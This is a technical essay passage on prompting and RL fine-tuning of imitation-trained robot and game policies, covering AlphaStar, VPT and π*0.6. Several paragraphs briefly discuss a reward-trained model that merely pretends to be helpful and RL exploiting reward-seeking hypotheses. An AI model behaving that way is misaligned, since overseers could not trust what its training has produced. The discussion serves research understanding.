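This is a large improvement, but it doesn't eliminate the habit. On LIBERO-PRO, which moves objects or changes the requested object, the best version of APT succeeded only 27% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues later compared APT with π0.5, though the two also differ in other ways. APT went to the right target somewhat more often when the instruction changed (50.1% against 44.6%) but less often when objects had moved (54.9% against 62.6%).

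Engineers can also change the training data so that the image alone no longer identifies the task. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 real-robot demonstrations of one task per scene and varied the number of demonstrations of four alternative tasks. The policy succeeded at the alternatives in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of them, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two.

*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built this way, with up to 16 tasks in the same scene. The starting scene leaves 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 in LIBERO. After training on this data, π0.5 scored between 84% and 100% for choosing the right action in the four types of scene, and between 6% and 20% when the instruction was blank. It had clearly learned to use instructions it had seen, but it often couldn't work out what a new combination of familiar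 words meant, and its scores on those instructions fell to between 30% and 58%. In a separate test on one type of scene, doubling the number of demonstrations per task did not narrow this gap.

### When the input doesn't separate the demonstrators

A prompt can also fail by leaving out something that matters. "Put the nut on the rod" doesn't identify the operator, so the policy learns a mixture of how everyone did it. In the nut-placing experiment described earlier, mixing operators of unequal skill lowered success. Labels such as π0.7's are one way to add this information.

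Data from different robots can also interfere because the same number may be a joint angle for one robot and a hand position for another. *HiMoE-VLA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of action format in CALVIN, a simulator in which a robot arm receives five tasks in a row. Trained on joint-angle data from one environment, π0 completed 3.81 tasks on average. Adding data from three other environments, with actions recorded as hand movements, lowered this to 3.55. Adding LIBERO data in a shared format also lowered the score, from 3.78 to 3.50, so format wasn't the only cause. These experiments varied the action format and the scenes but not the robot, so they measure only part of the effect of pooling data from many robots.

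Du and colleagues then replaced some layers with sets of small subnetworks and had the network select which ones to use for each input. With this design, the data in the other format raised the score from 3.83 to 4.01. An ordinary network with at least as many active weights reached only 3.80, so size doesn't explain the gain. The input apparently let the policy distinguish the sources, and the loss came from forcing them through the same layers. Such interference is a defect of the network, whereas even a perfect imitator would reproduce the mixture of nut operators unless the input revealed who was acting.

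### Averaging and choosing

When demonstrators disagree, a policy can average their actions or choose one of them. The average can be an action no demonstrator would take, as with the steering angles at a junction. Choosing one action avoids this, but it may not be the one the user wanted.

The output layer determines which of these is possible. A network that outputs a single action and trains on squared error can only average. So can one that outputs a single bell curve, because the best-fitting curve has its peak at the mean. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, analyse two designs that can choose:

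- **A hidden code.** The network receives extra numbers that stand for whatever the observation leaves open, such as which way to turn. During training, a second network works out the code from the recorded action. When the policy runs, a program draws the code at random. If training pushes the codes too strongly towards random draws, they no longer carry enough information to keep the options apart.
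- **Diffusion or flow.** The policy starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into an action, so different starting numbers can lead to different routes. *MARS Policy* (2026) identifies this random start as what makes the choice possible. But similar starting numbers usually give similar actions, so unless the network switches very sharply between routes, some starts end up in between.

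A policy that outputs tokens, as Gato does, can also choose between "left" and "right", because it can give both high probability and give "straight ahead" almost none.

Averaging may do less harm in practice than the steering example suggests. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow policies with single-action policies of the same architecture on 28 benchmarks. The two performed about equally well on most benchmarks, and flow was clearly better only on a few tasks that needed high precision. When the robot carried out the mean of 64 actions sampled from a flow policy, success fell only from 97% to 95% at pushing a T-shaped block, from 99% to 97% at kitchen tasks and from 80% to 76% at hanging up a tool. If the samples had fallen into clearly separate groups, averaging them should have done much more damage. Data pooled from many operators may contain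 more disagreement than these benchmarks.

π0.5, a VLA with a flow output, usually heads straight for one object, not for a point between two, so averaging can't explain why VLAs pick up the wrong object either. The scene or a memorised place often influences the choice more than the instruction's meaning does.

### A defect or a disposition?

These failures can be read as defects of an imperfect simulator. The training data never paired the familiar scene with the new instruction, so the data don't determine what should happen, and the network repeats what demonstrators usually did in that scene. The failures can also be read as a tendency of the network itself, because they persist whatever the user types.

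Showing that a behavior persists under different instructions is not enough to establish the second reading. The studies that changed instructions used written ones, and a goal image or an example trajectory might still change the behavior. Retraining the network or blocking a route inside it doesn't show which reading is right either, because both change the network and could remove a disposition stored in its weights.

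Even if the tendency does belong to the network, it looks more like a habit of movement than a goal. LIBERO-PRO reports that when a bottle of salad dressing was removed from the scene, the policy still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on air. If its goal had been to get the bottle, it would have had reason to look for it.

A better test would train two copies of a network on the same scenes and tasks, with every task recorded under its own instruction in every scene. Only the proportions would differ, so that in a given scene the first copy's data mostly showed the bottle being picked up and the second's mostly showed the can. If the first copy tends towards the bottle and the second towards the can, the tendency comes from the data. If both tend towards the bottle even when the instruction names the can, the tendency probably comes from the network, because the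 demonstrators in the recordings pick up the can when given that instruction and the loss penalises doing otherwise.

The existing results favour the first reading. Two extra demonstrations per task greatly weakened the habit in Fang and colleagues' experiment, and π0.5 mostly followed familiar instructions in RoboFollow, where every scene allowed several tasks. It still made some errors, even in situations its training had covered. These are probably ordinary prediction errors if they are scattered, but if networks trained on different data keep making the same ones, that would be evidence of a disposition the prompt doesn't control.

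## What does reinforcement learning do to a mixture of demonstrators?

Unlike prompting, RL fine-tuning changes the network's weights, by rewarding the policy for the outcomes of its own actions. It starts from the reference policy, an imitation-trained network that still reproduces the mixture of all the demonstrators in its data.

Reinforcement learning that maximises only reward doesn't preserve the mixture, because the optimal policy puts all its probability on whatever scores highest and none on behaviour that scores almost as well. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". The blog version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives the example of a language model rewarded for any text containing the word "Paris". One mention earned the full reward, but the trained model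 repeated the word as often as possible.

### Reward minus a penalty

To prevent collapse, engineers often charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\left[R(\xi)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(\xi)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\xi)}\right]$$

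The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is large when the new policy often does things that the reference policy would rarely do, and β sets the price. If the policy controls everything that happens in a trajectory, the solution is

$$\pi^*(\xi) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\xi)\, e^{R(\xi)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each behaviour's old probability is multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the solution into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*.

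Suppose two demonstrators are equally likely, and the first always earns a reward of 1 and the second always earns 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the first demonstrator a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73%. Moving from 50% to 73% raises the average reward by 0.23 and adds a KL penalty of 0.11. Moving to 100% would raise the average reward by 0.5 but add a penalty of 0.69. At β = 0.1, these penalties are a tenth as large, and the optimal policy gives the first demonstrator a probability of more than 99.99%.

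Most demonstrators succeed only some of the time. In that case the penalised optimum reweights the demonstrators and also changes what it takes from each:

$$p^*(i) \propto p(i)\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi_i}\left[e^{R(\xi)/\beta}\right]$$

Suppose operator A succeeds in 90% of attempts and operator B in 30%, with equal amounts of data and a reward of 1 for success. As β approaches 0, A's weight approaches 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. B's weight approaches 25% rather than 0 because B's successful attempts earn the same reward as A's. The policy ends up with the same mixture of both operators' successes that a "success" label in the prompt would select.

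### Success as evidence

This agreement with the label is no accident. Korbak and colleagues read the solution as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior. Let the reward be the logarithm of the probability that a run counts as a success. At β = 1, the solution is then

$$\pi^*(\xi) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\xi)\; p(\text{success} \mid \xi)$$

which is the reference policy conditioned on success. A smaller β acts like stronger evidence. At β = 0.1, the update is the same as if ten independent judges had each reported a success. With no penalty, as Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, put it, the update is infinite.

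On this reading, RL fine-tuning builds a prompt into the weights, and the policy is still a simulator. Hubinger and colleagues call the corresponding claim about language models trained on human feedback the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". They also consider the alternative that such training produces some sort of agent. They warn that researchers may not be able to tell from the reward which condition the model has learned. A model rewarded for helpfulness could be predicting a very helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful. Similarly, a robot rewarded whenever a camera shows a neat shirt could be imitating people who fold well or people who tuck the creases underneath.

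The reading fits text better than control, because a language model writes the whole text, while a robot policy chooses only the actions and the outcome also depends on chance. In the earlier example, a robot can place an object in a bin for a certain 6 points or throw it for a one-in-five chance of 10 points. Suppose β = 1 and demonstrators choose each method half the time. Multiplying every run's probability by the exponential of its reward gives throwing 92%, but part of that increase comes from making lucky throws more common, which a policy can't do. The optimal policy under the penalised objective weights each method by the exponential of its average reward, so it places the object 98% of the time. RL therefore avoids the error that return conditioning makes.

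For single actions, the corresponding formula uses the advantage:

$$\pi^*(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\; e^{A(o,a)/\beta}$$

Zhou and Levine (2026) give this as the solution in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* when the situations are held fixed. It doesn't account for the different situations that a changed policy reaches.

Commenters on the blog version disagreed about whether staying close to the prior is desirable. One argued that the best action is not random, so a policy should often converge on a single choice. Someone answering another commenter's question about models that interact with an environment attributed the disagreement to whether people want a decision-maker that acts in the world or a model of a probability distribution. A shirt-folding robot is a decision-maker, whereas a traffic simulation has to model the distribution because it must include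 rare manoeuvres.

### When a prompt can do the same work

Imitation training can produce some of this improvement without any reward in the loss. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) prove in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* that multiplying a policy's action probabilities by any non-negative, non-decreasing function of the advantage makes the policy better, or at least no worse. The exponential above is one such function.

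The proof has two steps. In any situation, the reference policy's average advantage is zero by definition. The new policy's average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[A\, f(A)]}{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(A)]} \;\ge\; 0$$

because f gives the most weight to actions with high advantages. The second step uses a standard result: a policy whose average advantage is at least zero in every situation collects at least as much reward overall as the reference policy.

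Now let I be the label "this action improves on the average". Bayes' rule gives the behaviour of an ideal imitator that receives this label:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, I) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\; p(I \mid o, a)$$

If actions with higher advantages are more likely to carry the label, p(I | o, a) serves as f, so conditioning on the label yields a better policy. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) state this result alongside the KL-penalised one in *π*0.6* and use it to train a robot policy with "Advantage: positive" in its input.

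Raising the label's effect to a higher power, as classifier-free guidance does, can improve performance further. Frans and colleagues tried this with goals as labels, where the recordings show which actions lead to which places. Raising the power from 1 to 3 increased the success rate from 4% to 30% in a very large simulated maze and from 13% to 37% in a task with a single cube. On some tasks, performance fell when the power was too high, probably because the policy moved too far from the data.

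A label that gives the advantage as a number is less suitable. An ideal imitator asked for an advantage of 2 avoids actions with an advantage of 3, since they don't match the request. Zhou and Levine solve this by using two labels, a high one y₊ and a low one y₋. If each label equals the true advantage plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, then

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o, y_+)}{\pi(a \mid o, y_-)}\right)^{w} \propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\; e^{A(o,a)/\beta}, \qquad \frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{w\,(y_+ - y_-)}{\sigma^2}$$

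The squared terms in the two bell curves cancel, leaving only a term proportional to the advantage. Comparing the network's outputs under two prompts therefore gives the exact KL-penalised solution for a single action.

Real networks often fall short of this because the label has too little effect on their actions. Zhou and Levine found that changing the requested advantage from low to high changed an ordinary advantage-conditioned policy's actions less than half as much as redrawing the random numbers used to generate them. They had to change the training as well, partly by having the network learn only the difference that the label makes to an unlabelled policy. Their method then outperformed earlier RL methods on 26 tasks. It still needs advantage estimates to identify good actions, so the prompt replaces only the last step of RL, in which those estimates are used to change the policy.

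### Weak penalties and unfinished training

The Bayesian reading is not very informative about the result when β is small. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes β = 1 as far above the values commonly used to train language models on automatically checked answers, such as 0.04. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, β = 0.04 multiplies the odds of a successful behaviour by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. If the reference policy succeeds in only one run in a million, the trained policy succeeds in more than 99.99% of runs. At β = 1, it would succeed in about three in a million. The policy at β = 0.04 is formally still a conditioned imitator, but it behaves almost nothing like the demonstrators usually did.

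The rare behaviour may also be something no demonstrator would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study an ideal Bayesian imitator in a situation unlike any in its data. The imitator must give some probability to the hypothesis that the demonstrators would start maximising the reward there, because nothing they did before rules that out. If the new situation and the reward are both simple to describe, this probability isn't tiny, and a policy can maximise the reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays small. More data reduces the problem only very slowly, since simple new situations keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model and found that RL exploited the probability the model still gave to simple behaviour. They call the result bad but not catastrophic.

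The penalty can fail in the opposite direction when actions are continuous. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines reference policies that output a bell curve over movements. Far from the demonstrations, the curve can become extremely narrow even though the network has no good basis for its prediction. If a movement shifts by 1 cm, the penalty before multiplying by β is 0.5 when the standard deviation is 1 cm, but 50 when it is 0.1 cm. The larger penalty keeps the policy close to what may be a poor guess, and training becomes slow and unstable.

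Some training uses no explicit penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites successful large-scale examples with language models. In lecture slides on RL fine-tuning, Lambert notes that the formula doesn't apply to such cases, but that learning from the policy's own samples still favours solutions close to the starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found this tendency in both language and robot models. Among the policies that solve a new task, RL tended to find one with a small KL divergence from the original, while additional imitation training could end up much further away. This closeness helps preserve old skills, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy keeps the demonstrators' proportions.

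*Echo Chamber* (2025) trained language models from scratch on a known mixture of mathematics problem collections, then used RL to reward correct answers. The collections, which correspond to demonstrators here, had differently formatted solutions. Within one pass through the RL data, the models switched almost entirely to the format of a single collection. The accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts rose by about 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 64 was right fell towards the end of training. A larger KL penalty preserved some of the other formats, while removing the penalty led to similar performance.

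Even with a penalty, training may not reach the solution. Engineers often stop early, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that some ways of estimating the penalty produce systematically wrong updates. A limited network may also be unable to represent the solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained toy models that choose each token based only on the previous one. Nearly all their outputs became valid, but variety fell towards zero and the models moved away from the target distribution. A model of the same type could have stayed much closer to the target, but only 43% of its outputs would have been valid.

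### Repeated rounds

Engineers can also run RL in rounds, using the policy from each round as the reference for the next. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, if every round reaches its optimum, round i ends at the same policy as a single round with a penalty of β/i. Ten rounds at β = 1 would therefore match one round at β = 0.1, which gives the better of the two demonstrators more than 99.99% of the probability.

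Despite this equivalence, repeated rounds can in practice reach behaviour that a single round cannot. Suppose demonstrators move a robot's hand at an average of 10 cm per second, with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is one point per centimetre per second. At β = 1, each round raises the average speed by 1, so after 20 rounds the hand moves at 30 cm per second. The original imitator would reach that speed about once in 10⁸⁹ movements. In theory, one round at β = 0.05 gives the same result, but training can only reward movements that the policy tries, and the original imitator would never try one that fast. With repeated rounds, each new policy tries slightly higher speeds than the last, until it reaches speeds that no demonstrator showed.

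Repeating the training also changes an action's advantage, because later rounds measure it by what the trained policy does next rather than by what the demonstrators did. In the card game from Douglas and colleagues, random players who open with a diamond usually lose by playing a heart later. They win only a quarter of their games, against half for those who open with a heart, so the first round at β = 0.1 lowers the probability of opening with a diamond from 50% to 8%. It also teaches the policy to continue with diamonds whenever it opens with one. In the second round, an opening diamond therefore almost always leads to a win, and its probability rises to 92%. The overall success rate rises from 37.5% to 54% after the first round and 96% after the second.

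### Why the argument from incentives lapses

Janus argued that a predictor isn't rewarded for bringing about particular outcomes, because it trains on recordings that its outputs can't affect. In RL, the network's outputs do affect the data it trains on. The Bayesian reading doesn't restore janus's condition, since it describes the policy that training would reach at the optimum, while janus's argument was about what is rewarded during training.

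Using an imitation loss does not make the argument hold either, because the training process as a whole selects for outcomes even though each network only predicts recorded actions. Amin and colleagues train with that loss on human demonstrations and the policy's own attempts, labelled by advantage, so in later rounds the reference policy is a mixture of people and earlier policies. For example, runs that skip tight parking spaces avoid scrapes and earn a positive label, so the next policy imitates them when asked for good driving.

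This selection doesn't prove that the network has acquired aims, since a habit of driving past tight spaces would earn the same reward. But there is no longer a reason to think that training gives aims no advantage, even with a KL penalty. The penalty discourages behaviour that is unlikely under the reference policy, but when two behaviours are equally likely under that policy, training still favours the one that leads to more reward.

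## What happened when imitation-trained policies were given rewards?

In theory, RL with a KL penalty reweights the demonstrators and leaves a mixture of them, but engineers may add rewards or weaken the penalty as training goes on. How much of the mixture remains depends on the initial policy, the rewards and how training kept the policy near its starting point.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. A policy chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and wins or loses after thousands of steps. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first program to reach Grandmaster, the game's top league.

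In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained networks to imitate people. They trained one network for each of the game's three races, the sides a player can choose, on 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22% of players. The input included a summary of the recorded player's strategy, called z, which listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. They left z blank in 10% of the examples so the network could play with or without it. When z was included, it could be used as a prompt to request one person's opening.

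Training the networks further to imitate 16,000 games won by players rated above 6200 raised their win rate against a built-in computer opponent from 87% to 96%. Against people online, the imitation-trained networks earned an average rating of 3699, which was higher than 84% of players but more than 2,500 points below those experts. Compounding error may explain much of the gap.

In the next stage, the reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A KL penalty kept each network close to its imitation-trained version throughout. In some games, Vinyals and colleagues also gave the network a z from a random human game and could add a reward for following it. For openings, this reward depended on how many changes it would take to make the network's build order match the requested one. In other games, the network received no z and could play any strategy.

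DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) explains why the human strategies needed this protection. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, and ordinary RL improves the easier ones first. The rest then seem worse by comparison, and the policy abandons them before it has learned to play them well. A policy trained on the card game from Douglas and colleagues could abandon the opening diamond for the same reason.

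The opponents also encouraged varied play. Each network trained for 44 days in a league of almost 900 players, most of them frozen copies from earlier in training. Some players, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main networks or in the league as a whole. The researchers regularly reset many of the exploiters to the imitation-trained weights, so they started again from an imitation of human play.

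The final networks earned ratings between 5835 and 6275, above 99.8% of ranked players. They received no z in these games. Diego Schwimer, a professional player, described AlphaStar's strategies and style as "entirely its own". But some human habits remained. The interface let AlphaStar select any set of units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than people can, but AlphaStar didn't seem to exploit this. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the human data.

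### VPT and the diamond pickaxe

OpenAI's Minecraft model first imitated a much larger and less orderly group of demonstrators. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) collected about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing the game. The videos didn't show which keys the players had pressed, so the team hired people to play for about 2,000 hours and recorded their keyboard and mouse input. They used these recordings to train a second network to infer the actions from the video. This network used later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes the task much easier than predicting what a player will do next. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly, and the team used it to label the online videos.

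The policy then learned to imitate the labelled videos. Early versions often did nothing in more than 95% of frames, compared with 35% for people, so the team removed idle frames from the data. The resulting policy could chop trees, swim and hunt, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the hired players made 5.44. Training it further to imitate videos about starting a new game increased that rate 2.5 times but added no new skills.

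Baker and colleagues then rewarded this early-game policy for progress towards a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes. Each attempt lasted 10 minutes. The policy earned points for every item on the way, with later items worth more:

| Items | Points available |
|---|---|
| Logs, planks, sticks and a crafting table | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe and furnace | 4 |
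| Coal and torches | 4 |
| Iron ore, iron ingots and an iron pickaxe | 12 |
| Diamonds | 2.67 each, without limit |
| Diamond pickaxes | 8 each, without limit |

A policy that started from random weights earned almost no reward in this scheme. A policy that started from the general imitator reached about 13 points and learned to make furnaces, but not to smelt iron in them. One that started from the early-game policy reached 25 points. After 1.4 million attempts, it made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same goal did these in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes, respectively.

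A KL penalty discouraged the policy from forgetting what it had learned by imitation. The penalty's weight started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each round of updates, so after about 4,000 rounds it was roughly 0.027. Baker and colleagues found that a high weight kept the policy from pursuing the reward, while a low one failed to protect its skills. They started with a high weight to protect those skills early in training, then lowered it so the policy could pursue the reward.

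Their formula also puts the two policies in the opposite order from the usual penalty:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right]$$

This term is large when the new policy gives little probability to something the imitator often does, so it directly penalizes forgetting. Take two equally likely demonstrators, one who always earns a reward of 1 and one who always earns 0. With a weight of 0.1, this order leaves the second demonstrator about 5% of the probability, while the usual order leaves less than 0.01%.

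Without the penalty, the policy learned to collect only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which are worth at most 4 points. The starting policy could already get all four. Progress stalled after 100,000 episodes. Baker and colleagues think the policy lost later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while learning to chop wood. Those skills had not yet earned any reward, so nothing in the training preserved them.

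This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The team didn't test the supposedly lost skills separately, and each version had only one training run. The version without the penalty also needed a lower learning rate, and it may have explored too little to discover the next item, because the penalty had replaced the bonus for varied actions that RL often includes.

The rewarded policy had no prompt, so nobody could direct it to make anything other than a pickaxe. In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues trained the general imitator on video captions. Given the text "I'm going to collect seeds", it collected more seeds. When it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and the text prompt was for a wooden one, it often made the stone one, as most players would. Baker and colleagues mention RL with a task label as another way to make such a policy steerable, but they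 didn't try it.

### π*0.6

Physical Intelligence released π*0.6 in November 2025. Its method, RECAP, uses rewards to improve a policy while keeping the imitation loss, and the network learns from both good and bad behaviour. Amin and colleagues first trained a general vision-language-action model (VLA) on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then made specialists for laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes.

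Each round for a specialist begins with the robot attempting its task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty for failure, so it favours both success and speed.

A second network, the value model, learns to predict from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain until success. It has the same design as the policy but is smaller. If V is minus the predicted number of steps, the advantage of an action at time t is

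$$A_t = V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t) - 50$$

The robot takes 50 steps a second, so this compares predictions one second apart. Suppose the value model first predicts 1,000 remaining steps. If it predicts 900 a second later, the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, and the advantage is 50. If the robot instead drops something and the prediction rises to 1,300, the advantage is −350. Amin and colleagues rescale the values for each task, which doesn't affect the comparison.

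A program then gives each action a text label, "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where imitation had produced a reliable but slow policy, they lowered this share to about 10%.

The share of actions labeled positive limits how much the label can change an ideal imitator's behavior. If 40% of the recorded actions in a situation are positive, asking for "positive" can make an action at most 2.5 times as probable as it was without the label. If only 10% are positive, it can make an action at most 10 times as probable. These changes are modest for one action, but they add up over a task that takes thousands of steps.

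Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value model predicts, so even a clumsy correction counts as good behaviour. Amin and colleagues justify this label by assuming that experts correct mistakes well, but they acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task, that operators' corrections vary in quality, and that corrections do little for subtler matters such as speed. Corrections mainly help with large mistakes, which the robot might never work out how to fix by itself.

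The policy then trains on all the data collected for the task so far, including the original demonstrations, with the label in its input. The researchers leave the label out 30% of the time so that the policy can also act without it. They start both networks from the general pretrained weights in each round, because continuing from the last specialist could let the policy drift. Earlier specialists influence the next one only through the recordings of their attempts.

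The results below compare each final specialist with a policy that had practised only on demonstrations of the task:

| Task and time limit | Attempts alone / with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | 300 / 0 in each of two rounds | 50% more successes per hour over the two rounds; success rate above 90% |
| Folding 11 kinds of laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 seconds | 450 / 287 | More than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures |
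| Making a double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 / 429 in one round | More than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures |
| Building, labelling and stacking a box, 600 seconds | 600 / 360 in each of two rounds | Twice as many successes per hour after the second round, following a drop after the first |

The starting policy here had already been pretrained with advantage labels. The specialists also outperformed π0.6, the version trained by plain imitation. One ran an espresso machine for 13 hours, and another built boxes that a factory used for packaging. The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence that the reward itself helped, because no operator corrected the robot in those rounds.

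Amin and colleagues also tried two other RL methods on the same T-shirt data. The first, advantage-weighted regression, imitates actions with higher advantages more strongly and largely ignores the worst ones. It produced a fairly reliable but much slower policy. The second was a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which directly raises the probability of actions with positive advantages and limits the size of each change. It was stable only when that limit was very tight. Neither method improved much on the starting policy.

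The researchers say that sharing RECAP's data gave the other methods a slight advantage. That claim seems fair for weighted regression, but PPO works best when it learns from fresh attempts by the current policy, and collecting those on real robots every few updates would have been too expensive. The comparison shows that training with labels makes better use of a fixed set of recordings, but not how PPO would do with a good simulator.

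In another test, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar faced up at the end, and the starting policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the specialist succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to RL without any corrections, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test, so it is unclear whether the reward alone removed the mistake.

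### RL fine-tuning of other VLAs

Most other work on VLAs in 2025 and 2026 has used simulation, where fresh attempts are cheap and PPO is practical. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its loss as

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\right]$$

where A is the estimated advantage and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the policy tried it. With ε at 0.2, the loss stops rewarding an increase once a good action has become 20% more probable. The next batch of attempts starts the count again from the new policy. After 20 batches, an action could be 38 times as probable as it was at first. Clipping therefore keeps each change small without tying the policy to the demonstrators, as a penalty towards the reference policy does.

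*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with imitation on one simulated task, in which an arm puts an object into or onto a receptacle. Both versions started from OpenVLA, an open VLA with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The PPO version first imitated 140 demonstrations, then received rewards of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. The imitation version learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm. Adding more demonstrations brought no further improvement.

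The two policies did about equally well on familiar objects and tables, but the RL policy did 42.6% better on unfamiliar ones. It had little advantage when only the look of the scene changed. Its largest gains came when the object, the receptacle or the arm started in a new position, or when the object moved during the attempt. After a failed grasp, the RL policy went back for the object, while the imitation-trained policy carried on with the planned movement, probably because the planner's demonstrations never included such a failure.

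Liu and colleagues also show that the arm's movements during RL covered more of the workspace, and more gripper angles, than those of the imitator, which stayed close to the planner's paths. The RL movements come from training, when the policy was still exploring, so they don't show how varied its behaviour was at the end. The planner was also a single demonstrator with a consistent method, so there was no mixture of people's styles that RL could have reduced.

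RL can also find a new way of doing the whole task. Li (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, reports a phenomenon called "pushcut", in which the policy discovered movement patterns absent from its earlier training. A simple reward allows this. For example, if every demonstrator lifts a can and sets it beside a pot, but the reward depends only on where the can ends up, the policy earns just as much by pushing it there.

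Rewards do not always improve an imitation-trained policy. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025), ordinary PPO matched the alternatives on only one simulated task, and its performance collapsed on about half of the tasks. Adding an imitation loss, with a store of examples that began with 10 demonstrations, stabilised training. The average success rate rose to 93%, compared with 70% for a policy trained only by imitation on 10 demonstrations and 89% for one trained on 100. The policy also finished tasks faster than one trained only by imitation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) similarly keeps an imitation loss on real-robot data while the policy trains with RL.

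An imitation loss works much like VPT's penalty, since lowering it reduces the policy's KL divergence from the demonstrators, measured in the same direction that Baker and colleagues used. The policy can learn new behaviour, but the loss rises if it drops what the demonstrators did. This protects the demonstrators' behaviour only in situations that appear in the retained data.

Success rates on the rewarded task don't measure what else a policy has lost. Liu and colleagues tested only picking and placing, so a policy that had forgotten how to open drawers would have scored just as well. *CRL-VLA* (2026) distinguishes its question, whether VLAs can keep learning new tasks stably, from earlier RL work that aimed mainly at better generalisation and longer tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues found that policies stayed close to the original, which is a reason for optimism, but the narrowing of the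 language models in *Echo Chamber* calls for caution.

The evidence on prompts is a little more direct. In some tests, Liu and colleagues put two objects on the table and named one in the instruction, and RL did better than imitation when the objects were unfamiliar. So RL did not make the policy ignore its instruction altogether. But a policy can succeed more often in this test by gripping better, even if it chooses the named object no more reliably. To tell whether RL improved the grip or the choice, researchers would have to record which object the arm reached for before and after RL.

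### Agent, specialist or simulator?

In online matches against people, AlphaStar was close to a single agent for each race. It received no prompt, and professionals found its strategies unlike anyone else's. During training, the same networks also played openings on request, and DeepMind says each one represented many strategies. But the networks were rewarded for following those requests. A policy can follow a human opening because it predicts what that player would do or because it is rewarded for doing so, and AlphaStar's training encouraged both. Its online rating doesn't measure how faithfully the final networks could still play a requested opening.

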